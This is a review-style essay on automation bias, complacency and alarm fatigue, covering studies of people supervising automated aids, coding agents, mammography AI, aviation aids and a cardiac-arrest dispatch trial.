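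Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, argued that a better questionnaire would ask about monitoring under a heavy workload. They tested ten new questions on 475 people online and asked how often each would check an automated system in imaginary situations. Answers about monitoring had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency in these situations, while the older questionnaire had no significant relationship with it. This correlation accounts for about 18% of the variation between people, which may be an overestimate because both measures came from the same survey and nobody had to monitor anything.

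Prinzel found that confidence in one's own ability to monitor reduced the potential for complacency. But it also limited how people used automation to manage their workload, and increased other hazardous states of mind, such as daydreaming and fixating on one thing. These studies give little support for selecting operators by questionnaire, particularly since workload affects the same person so much.

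### Where people look and what they think about

Eye-tracking studies generally support the idea that attention moves away from the automated task. Merritt and colleagues review several in which people who missed the automation's failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed what it was doing. This link helps explain how failures go unnoticed, but classifying people as complacent because they missed a failure assumes what the study is supposed to show. People who looked less often may still have looked as often as was worthwhile.

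Attention can also drift without moving to another task. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) tested whether people's minds wander more when they supervise a reliable machine. Sixteen people watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles and stepped in when it was about to cause a collision. The autopilot chose the wrong side 27 times out of 67 in one session and only five times in another. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire on what they had just been thinking about, how much they trusted the system and how demanding the work felt.

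Participants trusted the unreliable autopilot less and found supervising it more demanding, but they reported about as many thoughts unrelated to the task with either autopilot. The researchers had expected reliable automation to encourage mind wandering. The share of reports that mentioned unrelated thoughts rose from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, whichever autopilot participants were watching. The study had only sixteen participants, too few to rule out a modest effect of reliability.

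This result fits the 1993 finding that reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task. It also suggests that people can miss a failure for two different reasons. A busy person may decide, sensibly or not, that the machine needs less watching, while a person with little to do may intend to watch but let their mind wander. Such wandering resembles the lapses that occur when people watch without a machine's help, and making the machine less reliable would not necessarily prevent it.

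More recent work has looked for signs of both problems in people's eyes. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether an autopilot's changes to altitude, speed, heading and flaps followed a simple rule. Participants waited 8 to 92 seconds for each change, and the session lasted about 90 minutes. When the wait was longer, they moved their eyes less and held each fixation longer before the change, then responded more slowly. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter. The first pattern may reflect disengagement during a quiet spell, and the second may reflect declining alertness.

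Longer waits had no clear effect on the accuracy of participants' judgements, which was about 90%. But the analysis left out the roughly 10% of changes that people didn't respond to, so it is unclear whether longer waits made people miss more changes. Eye movements only weakly predicted whether a response would be fast or slow. The best classifier was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so an alarm based on it would often go off at the wrong moment.

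### Supervising AI agents

AI agents, which carry out whole tasks such as writing and testing software, leave people with even more to check at once. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that current agents typically work from start to finish, and that users inspect only the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how experienced developers save effort by assuming that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Either shortcut may be worth taking for minor work, but the plan can look the same and the tests can still pass when the agent has made a mistake.

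In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct once, failed the automatic checks once, and passed them once despite a silent defect. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done.

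Participants were usually confident even when they missed a silent defect, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 such tasks for which they gave a rating. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, they went beyond the required checks, for instance by running an example or asking the agent to review its own work. But they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they did not realise what it meant. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would.

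Most of these people did check, but g in the rule was low. Asking them to check more often would not help much if they kept running the same uninformative test. People who regularly used AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects than people who did not, as one would expect if practice with the machine alone does not help. More skilled programmers did better, although the most advanced group had only seven people.

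The experiment does not show that these people were complacent in the strict sense. Although half of the code that passed the automatic checks contained a defect, a mistake had no real consequences, and one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to deserve more effort. In interviews with 12 other people, several said they checked less when the work mattered less or when the AI had been doing well.

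Eye movements were again an unreliable guide. Among people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, several of the gaze differences seen across the whole group disappeared, and one reversed. Time was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. When they fixed it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

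The effect of task order hinted at the cycle in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had produced one correct piece of code in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. A single success may have made people relax again, but those 11 cases came from six people. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

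## How a machine's errors become human errors

Many of the programmers who let an AI agent's silent defects through had checked its work, so skipped checks cannot fully explain why people adopt a machine's errors. A person may never look at the evidence that would expose the error, may look at it without recognising what it means, or may understand it and go along with the machine anyway. Alberdi (2009) warned that calling all of these "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy, because training and new procedures do not address every cause.

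Let s be the chance that a person looks at the evidence of an event that the machine has missed, r the chance that they recognise it once they look, and d the chance that they then drop a correct suspicion because the machine is silent. The chance of catching the event is

s × r × (1 − d)

Someone working alone has no machine to defer to, so d is zero. If that person looks at 90% of events and recognises 79% of those, they catch 71%. With a machine, the figure might fall to 39% because the person looks at only 49% of events, because they recognise only 43% of the events they look at, or because they drop 45% of their correct suspicions. All three causes produce the same number of missed events, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

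### Missed gauges and wrong instructions

In Skitka's flight experiment, students with an automated aid often missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23% followed all of them. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they have no comparable rate, but their total scores imply that they handled nearly all of the same six events correctly.

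On average, the students thought that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so exaggerated faith in the aid does not seem to explain their errors. Students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors. This belief correlated at 0.66 with following wrong instructions and at 0.44 with missing events. However, Skitka asked about it after the flights, so it may describe how students had worked without explaining why.

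Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) reported the experiment in *Does automation bias decision-making?* and stressed in the abstract that people without the aid had outperformed those with it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated this gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. The alarm is fair for the events that the aid got wrong, but the aid still improved performance overall.

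Skitka also tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed, by having 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs. The co-pilots also did multiplication problems. Pairs did no better than students flying alone. Across all crews, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unflagged events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Teaching students about both kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 but didn't reduce the number of events they missed, so the two errors probably have partly different causes.

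Professional pilots also showed automation bias. Mosier and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error, and Skitka reports that the bias persisted in a NASA simulation with two-pilot crews. That simulation had no solo pilots for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

A computer's wrong instruction can mislead someone who never looks at the gauges, and also someone who looks but believes the computer. Skitka used written scenarios to separate these possibilities. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, each time with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges. On average they did not prefer the computer, and they mostly followed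 whichever source was more reliable. Another 130 students, who read about a car or a nuclear power plant, showed no overall preference for the computer either.

Skitka concluded that students in the flight experiments had probably failed to check the gauges. But some may have seen the conflict between the aid and the gauges, felt unsure and pressed the button to be safe. The aid's wrong instructions always called for action, often when the gauges called for none. Students who read the scenarios about the car or the power plant also tended to follow whichever source called for action. Unlike a cockpit, though, the scenarios showed students the contradiction and gave them the exact reliability of each source.

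### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

Eye tracking can help show whether people looked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten readers from England's NHS breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first read 60 mammograms on their own. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial AI program from Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The researchers chose the cases so that the program would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 cases with no cancer. It was right about the other 26 cancers and six normal cases.

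For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixated (rested their gaze on a point) slightly less often, 0.44 times per second compared with 0.47. Correct suggestions did not change how they fixated. Readers had put less effort into searching, according to the full paper, published in *Radiology* in July 2026 and quoted by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*.

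Fixations also became slightly shorter, falling from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports this change for cancers that the AI missed, but the researchers' abstract reports it for normal cases that the AI wrongly marked.

The fixation rate fell far less than detection did, from about 14 fixations to 13 over a 30-second reading. It also doesn't indicate whether a reader looked at the tumour. A reader might have looked straight at it and dismissed it because it wasn't marked. The evidence that readers missed more cancers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they missed them because they searched less.

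Another possible explanation is that the readers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting abnormalities. In the second round, they reported fewer abnormalities both when the AI had missed a cancer and when it had marked healthy tissue. Their false-alarm rate in the normal cases fell from 79% to 61%, although simply following the AI's false marks should have raised it. All ten readers used the AI in the second round, so its effect is hard to separate from that of seeing the cases again.

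The scores beside the marks may also have reassured readers. In one normal case that AuntMinnie shows, the AI scored two regions at 35% and a third at 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, but only two did with it.

When an AI leaves a spot unmarked, a reader can often reasonably treat that as evidence against cancer. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a faint spot is cancer, and knows that the AI marks 85% of cancers and leaves 80% of normal cases unmarked. If the AI's errors are unrelated to how suspicious the spot looks to the reader, the absence of a mark should lower the estimate to about 2%. In Taib's test set, however, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and was right about only six of the 20 normal cases, so the absence of a mark was almost no evidence either way. A reader who gave it the same weight as in a screening clinic would do badly.

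### Where marks direct the eyes

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but it leaves less attention for a cancer somewhere else.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed people colonoscopy videos with and without computer marks. The computer detected polyps faster than the viewers did, but its marks did not make the viewers faster. With the marks, viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance, and they more often mistook normal tissue for something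 abnormal.

Shorter eye movements could affect detection, because the review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* links more gaze towards the edges of the image with higher detection rates. Zhou (2025) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they might also affect how well doctors later perform without the computer.

Marks on chest X-rays seemed to make radiologists search more widely. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) gave three radiologists 180 X-rays, 120 of which contained a nodule or a larger mass. The researchers drew boxes to imitate an AI program that correctly marked 80% of these abnormalities. When the box was correct, the radiologists' eyes reached the abnormality 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image. Their gaze also covered 10.5 percentage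 points more of the lungs. However, all three saw the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so some of the extra time may have come from unfamiliarity.

This gaze analysis covered only the correctly marked abnormalities. Accuracy on the other X-rays varied greatly between the radiologists. Twelve X-rays had an abnormality that was not marked in either session. One radiologist found eight of these abnormalities in the session without boxes but only two in the session with boxes, while the other two radiologists did slightly better in the session with boxes. Another 12 X-rays were normal but had a false box in the session with boxes. The radiologist who had done worse with boxes correctly judged seven of these to be normal without the false boxes, but only two with them.

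This reader was also the fastest of the three and, even without boxes, looked at the smallest share of the lungs. One person cannot establish a pattern, but a group's average may hide a large effect on a few members.

### Giving up a correct judgement

Radiologists have to find abnormalities and judge how suspicious they look. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

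| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestion was right, but the most experienced radiologists were much better at resisting a wrong one. Even they gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The drop from right to wrong advice includes any help the radiologists got from right advice, so they might have scored less than 80% on their own. The ratings also don't measure how closely anyone studied the image before agreeing with the suggestion. The team planned to use eye tracking in later work, according to Imaging Technology News (2023).

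Neither this experiment nor Taib's shows how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice. Dratsch's team simulated the AI, so its errors may have been easier or harder to spot than those of a real program. Taib's team used a real program, but it was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases. Frequent errors might make readers suspicious and weaken the effect, or they might mislead readers who expect a product to be reliable. Two-thirds of Taib's cases contained cancer. Cancer is rarer in a clinic, and people report rare targets less readily, so the readers' unaided hit rate of 71% might well have been lower there.

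The number of patients affected also depends on how often the machine misses a cancer. Suppose that six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and that the AI misses 15% of cancers. Among 10,000 women, it would miss nine. If a single reader's hit rate for those nine fell from 71% to 39%, the reader would miss about three more. That figure leaves out any cancers that the AI helped to find.

Dratsch's radiologists saw the advice before they gave a rating, so it may have affected how they examined the image. A better test of deference is whether people abandon an opinion they have already formed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues gave six radiologists deliberately altered AI advice. The radiologists followed the advice in 36.1% of cases when it came first, and revised their opinion towards it in 33.9% when they had already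 judged the case.

Forming an opinion first therefore gave them little protection. Some may have changed their minds after looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had changed a rating after seeing AI output. They said about equally often that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

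*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* provides clearer evidence that people can recognise the right answer and still defer to the machine. Trainees gave each simulated case a BI-RADS rating and separately decided how to manage the patient. When the AI's estimate was wrong but the trainees' rating was right, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. They combined a wrong rating with the right management in only 4.3%. When their rating was right, they had evidently taken in the image well enough, so making them look at it for longer might not have helped.

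Pathologists seem to defer to AI less often than radiologists, at least on one task. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it did pull estimates closer to the AI's figure. Experienced participants relied less on the AI. The 7% is not directly comparable with the radiologists' rates, because the tasks and the share of wrong advice differed.

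### When readers overrule the machine

Breast-screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, used this arrangement to compare how radiologists treat opinions from AI and from colleagues. Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first opinion came from a commercial AI program or from one of five other radiologists, and appeared as boxes that looked the same for both. The second readers could accept, remove or add boxes. In half of the cases, chosen at random, they knew who or what had drawn the original boxes.

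After adjusting for whether the first opinion was correct, the researchers found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from AI. They concluded that radiologists overturn wrong AI opinions more readily than wrong human ones. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the first opinion came from AI and 13.6% when they did not.

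Most of the corrections removed false marks, so this result only appears to contradict Taib's finding. Across human and AI first opinions, the second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers. Taib's readers also coped well with false marks and badly with missing ones. Unlike a missing mark, a false one gives the reader a particular place to examine.

The second readers also wrongly overruled the AI more often than they did human first readers. They dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. Some of their apparent scepticism may reflect the kind of mistakes the AI made. Second readers removed 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. If human first readers rarely marked such deposits, the AI's errors would have been easier to correct for reasons unrelated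 to trust.

Even with this scepticism, final decisions were correct less often when the AI read first (80.8% of cases) than when a radiologist did (85.0%). The AI also raised more false alarms. The high share of women with cancer may also have made the second readers more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

### The cost of disagreeing

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They name professional expertise, knowledge of AI and the difficulty of checking its output among the factors that affect automation bias. They also warn that an AI's explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, particularly among less experienced professionals, and conclude that getting people to check for themselves is the most promising approach. But they use automation bias and complacency interchangeably, so their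 conclusions do not show whether people failed to look or looked and deferred. They selected studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance, so the review cannot show how common either is.

People who spot an error may still hesitate to correct it if that takes more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people recruited online, who checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Some participants only had to say whether each figure was right, while others also had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected one.

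People who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of the AI's figures, whether wrong or right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people demand more evidence before they disagreed with the AI, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. Accepting a wrong figure and rejecting a right one counted equally in this task. In a hospital, where missing a tumour is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, the same shift could do serious harm. Beck and colleagues suggest testing whether radiologists and loan officers respond the same way.

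About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about AI a week earlier, and those with a more favourable view of it accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, although a longer run of correct figures might have had more effect.

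People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They spent an average of 55 seconds on each figure, whether they judged it correctly or not, so most of them had probably looked at the table and not understood what was wrong. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

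## How false alarms affect the response to real emergencies

People can also ignore a machine that is right, and researchers usually blame false alarms for this. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach, common in safety-related work, in which designers knowingly accept many false alarms. They set alarm thresholds very low so that the machine misses as few critical events as possible, and most of the alarms then turn out to be false. This approach is safe only if people still respond to the real alarms.

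### Compliance and reliance

A person can depend on an automated monitor in two ways. Compliance means responding when it raises an alarm, and reliance means assuming that nothing is wrong when it is silent. *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (Meyer, 2001) proposed this distinction after an experiment in which students ran a simulated production process with a warning indicator. The students adjusted only partly to the quality of the warnings, and they kept responding to warnings that carried no useful information. Meyer developed the idea further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*.

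Sensible compliance depends on the PPV, the share of alarms that are real. Sensible reliance depends on the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silences that are correct:

NPV = correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses)

False alarms mainly lower the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are real, so they should make people slower to respond to alarms. Misses mainly lower the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent periods with no emergency, so they should make people check more while the machine is silent. People who comply too readily with alarms make commission errors, such as acting on a false alarm. People who rely too much on the machine's silence make omission errors, such as failing to respond to an emergency it missed.

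Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether compliance and reliance are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they watched a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In 40 of the 80 test trials, the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, and the students had to press a key. One group had no aid, and a second had a perfect one that announced each failure aloud. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. A fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

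| Aid | Time to respond to a real alarm | Students' d′ for failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds (from the failure itself) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| Many misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Misses did not affect compliance. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded to its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid. But they relied on it very little. They caught about 95% of the failures it missed, and their joystick work suffered because they were watching the gauge. When the aid gave false alarms instead, students took about four times as long to respond to real alarms, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Although this aid never missed a failure, students who had it did worse at monitoring the gauge than students with no aid.

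The separation was incomplete, however. When the aid that raised false alarms was silent, it was always right, so students could have ignored the gauge until they heard an alarm. Yet they did worse at the joystick task during these silences than students without an aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that the constant interruptions may have disrupted them, or that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the machine altogether. The groups were small, and both poor aids were wrong in 40% of trials. Still, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, 2014) found the same asymmetry. How often the aid's silences were correct did not affect compliance, but how often its alarms were correct affected both reliance and compliance.

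In an earlier eye-tracking experiment that Dixon and colleagues describe, frequent false alarms drew people's attention towards the gauges that the alarms monitored and away from other tasks. A machine that raises many false alarms may keep its user watching, but the user may also neglect other work and respond more slowly.

### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms from a machine that has often raised false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured it in 138 students doing a demanding task. 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real, depending on the condition. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so they responded to roughly a quarter of alarms when a quarter were real. The other 10% responded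 to all or none. Bliss's dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the other task also had modest effects on response rates.

Matching is a poor strategy when a person cannot tell real alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are real and a person responds to a random 25% of them, they will make the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time. It would also mean missing every real event, so the number of right choices is a bad guide when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Let L be the harm of ignoring a real alarm and C the cost of responding to a false one. Responding to every alarm is better than ignoring every alarm when

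PPV × L > (1 − PPV) × C

When one in four alarms is real, responding to every alarm is better than ignoring them all if ignoring a real emergency does more than three times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Responding to a random selection of alarms is never better, on average, than both of these strategies.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports a wider mix of strategies. Participants did mental arithmetic in a simulated chemical plant while an automated monitor checked containers of the finished product. The monitor always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, from about 5% to 82%, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were real.

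In the first of four experiments, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half of the experiment, they responded to 16% of alarms when one in ten was real, and to almost all when at least seven in ten were. For 35 participants, half or fewer of the alarms were real. Of these participants, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

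The machine distinguished faulty containers from sound ones equally well throughout, so its credibility depended on how common faults were. An automated monitor that seems trustworthy in a test with many events may lose its users' confidence in a workplace where events are rare.

### When people can check an alarm

The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared in the second experiment, which let 80 new participants check the true state of a container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their arithmetic. Participants checked most alarms even when only one in ten was real, and nobody ignored more than 90%. Their decisions after alarms were right 98% of the time when one alarm in ten was real, but only 82% of the time when seven in ten were. Accuracy was lower with more reliable alarms because people who expected an alarm to be real often responded without checking.

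This caution reduced the number of arithmetic problems participants completed. In the three conditions where half or fewer of the alarms were real, they completed an average of about 61, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Making a check take 14 seconds changed little. Adding a third task had a larger effect, and when one alarm in ten was real, three of the 12 participants again ignored more than 90% of alarms.

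Workload also affected what people did when the machine was silent. In the second experiment, they almost never checked a silence when 98% of silences were correct, but checked about 40% of them when 93% were correct. When they also had the third task, they checked only about 9% at the 93% level. Having too much else to do can therefore keep people from checking a machine's silences as well as from answering its alarms.

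In these experiments, checking always gave the right answer. At work, the evidence may be ambiguous, but some professionals have good information of their own. Air traffic controllers, for example, watch aircraft on radar, and a conflict alert warns them when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five facilities and judged 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert appeared.

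This is good evidence that frequent false alarms don't always make experts careless. But a controller who has already seen a conflict doesn't need the alert, so the result is weaker evidence about conflicts that a controller has overlooked. Five facilities may also be too few to detect a modest effect.

The share of air traffic control alerts that are false varies widely. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. They based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace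 over 11 months to be false. A controller there would have seen almost no real alerts from which to learn that the system could be right.

Drivers can also look for hazards themselves. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds when the system's errors included false alarms, even if the warnings were fairly reliable. Other driving studies have found benefits from imperfect warnings, so false alarms do not always make a warning system useless.

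### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Hospital staff who hear too many alarms can become less responsive to them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen crosses a limit, but a loose sensor can also set them off. Even an accurate alarm may need no action, for instance if the patient's oxygen dips for a moment and recovers. The share of alarms that need action can therefore be much lower than the share that are accurate.

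A nurse can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient, which ought to limit the cry-wolf effect. But the nurse may have to leave another patient to do so, and is often as busy as the participants in Manzey's fourth experiment. Suppose a ward has 1,000 alarms a day, 50 of which need action. Spending one minute on every alarm would take almost 17 hours of staff time.

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to widen the limits that trigger them. Suppose this removes 600 of 1,000 daily alarms, including five of the 50 that needed action. Staff save ten hours a day, and the share of alarms needing action rises from 5% to 11%. However, the monitors now miss five more events a day. If nurses previously responded in time to 40 of the 50 events, they would have to respond in time to more than 40 of the remaining 45 for patients to benefit overall, raising their response rate from 80% to above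 89%.

An alarm-reduction programme can halve the number of alarms without helping patients. To judge one, a hospital needs to know how quickly staff respond to real events and how many real events no longer trigger an alarm. Replacing loose or worn sensors removes false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive to the patient's condition. Alarms can also indicate how likely a real event is. Manzey and colleagues cite evidence that such alarms improve decisions when people have no other information.

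### The Copenhagen trial

From September 2018 to December 2019, Blomberg and colleagues ran a live test of whether alerts from Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software would help dispatchers recognise more arrests. The software analysed 169,049 calls but failed to analyse another quarter of the centre's calls because its servers were overloaded. When it detected a possible arrest on an eligible call, a random-number program determined whether the dispatcher would see the alert. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

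The program randomised 5,242 calls, showing the alert on 2,581 and suppressing it on 2,661. The researchers excluded 4,283 calls that turned out not to be cardiac arrests and another 305 for other reasons, such as someone starting chest compressions before the call. This left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests analysed | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
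| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = .15), yet the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* presents these figures as validating the software's live support for dispatchers. The trial does not rule out a useful effect, though. An approximate 95% confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from 1.6 percentage points fewer arrests recognised with alerts to 6.8 points more.

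The trial also had less room to show a benefit than its designers expected. They had chosen its size to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without seeing the alert, so the rate could have risen by only 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The arrests in the trial were easier to recognise than average because the trial included only those the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 77.5% of all 1,110 arrests in the calls the software analysed.

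The software's hit rate for those 1,110 arrests was 85.0%, and its false-alarm rate was 2.6%. The number of real and false alarms follows from these figures:

- Real alarms: 1,110 × 0.850 ≈ 944
- False alarms: (169,049 − 1,110) × 0.026 ≈ 4,366
- PPV: 944 ÷ (944 + 4,366) ≈ 17.8%

When dispatchers themselves judged a call to be an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. Their false-alarm rate was only 0.4%.

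The software that Blomberg and colleagues describe as outperforming dispatchers recognised a larger share of cardiac arrests, but it also raised over six times as many false alarms. Based on the published rates, d′, a measure of how well arrests are distinguished from other calls, was about 2.98 for the software and 3.41 for the dispatchers. If the software's threshold had been strict enough to match the dispatchers' false-alarm rate, it would have found only about 63% of arrests. This estimate makes the usual assumption that scores for arrests and for other calls follow bell curves of equal width, and the dispatchers had seen alerts on some of the calls. Still, it was not unreasonable for dispatchers to trust their own judgement over an alert.

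Acting on every alert might still have been worthwhile. Dispatchers in the trial would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, and the centre would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra urgent responses for each additional arrest recognised. Most of the false alerts would not have added an urgent response, because those callers were already getting one.

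### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and recommended more training and fewer false alarms. The cry-wolf effect is a plausible explanation, because only 18% of the alerts were for real cardiac arrests. But the software showed about five randomised alerts a day across the whole centre, about one of which was a real arrest. If false alarms were to blame, the problem was probably the high proportion of false alerts rather than the number of alerts.

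The trial did not measure trust, and dispatchers may have taken the alerts seriously but wanted to check them first. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after seeing an alert, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared when it was suppressed. They seem to have handled calls in much the same way with or without the alert, perhaps because they were already asking the questions needed to identify an arrest.

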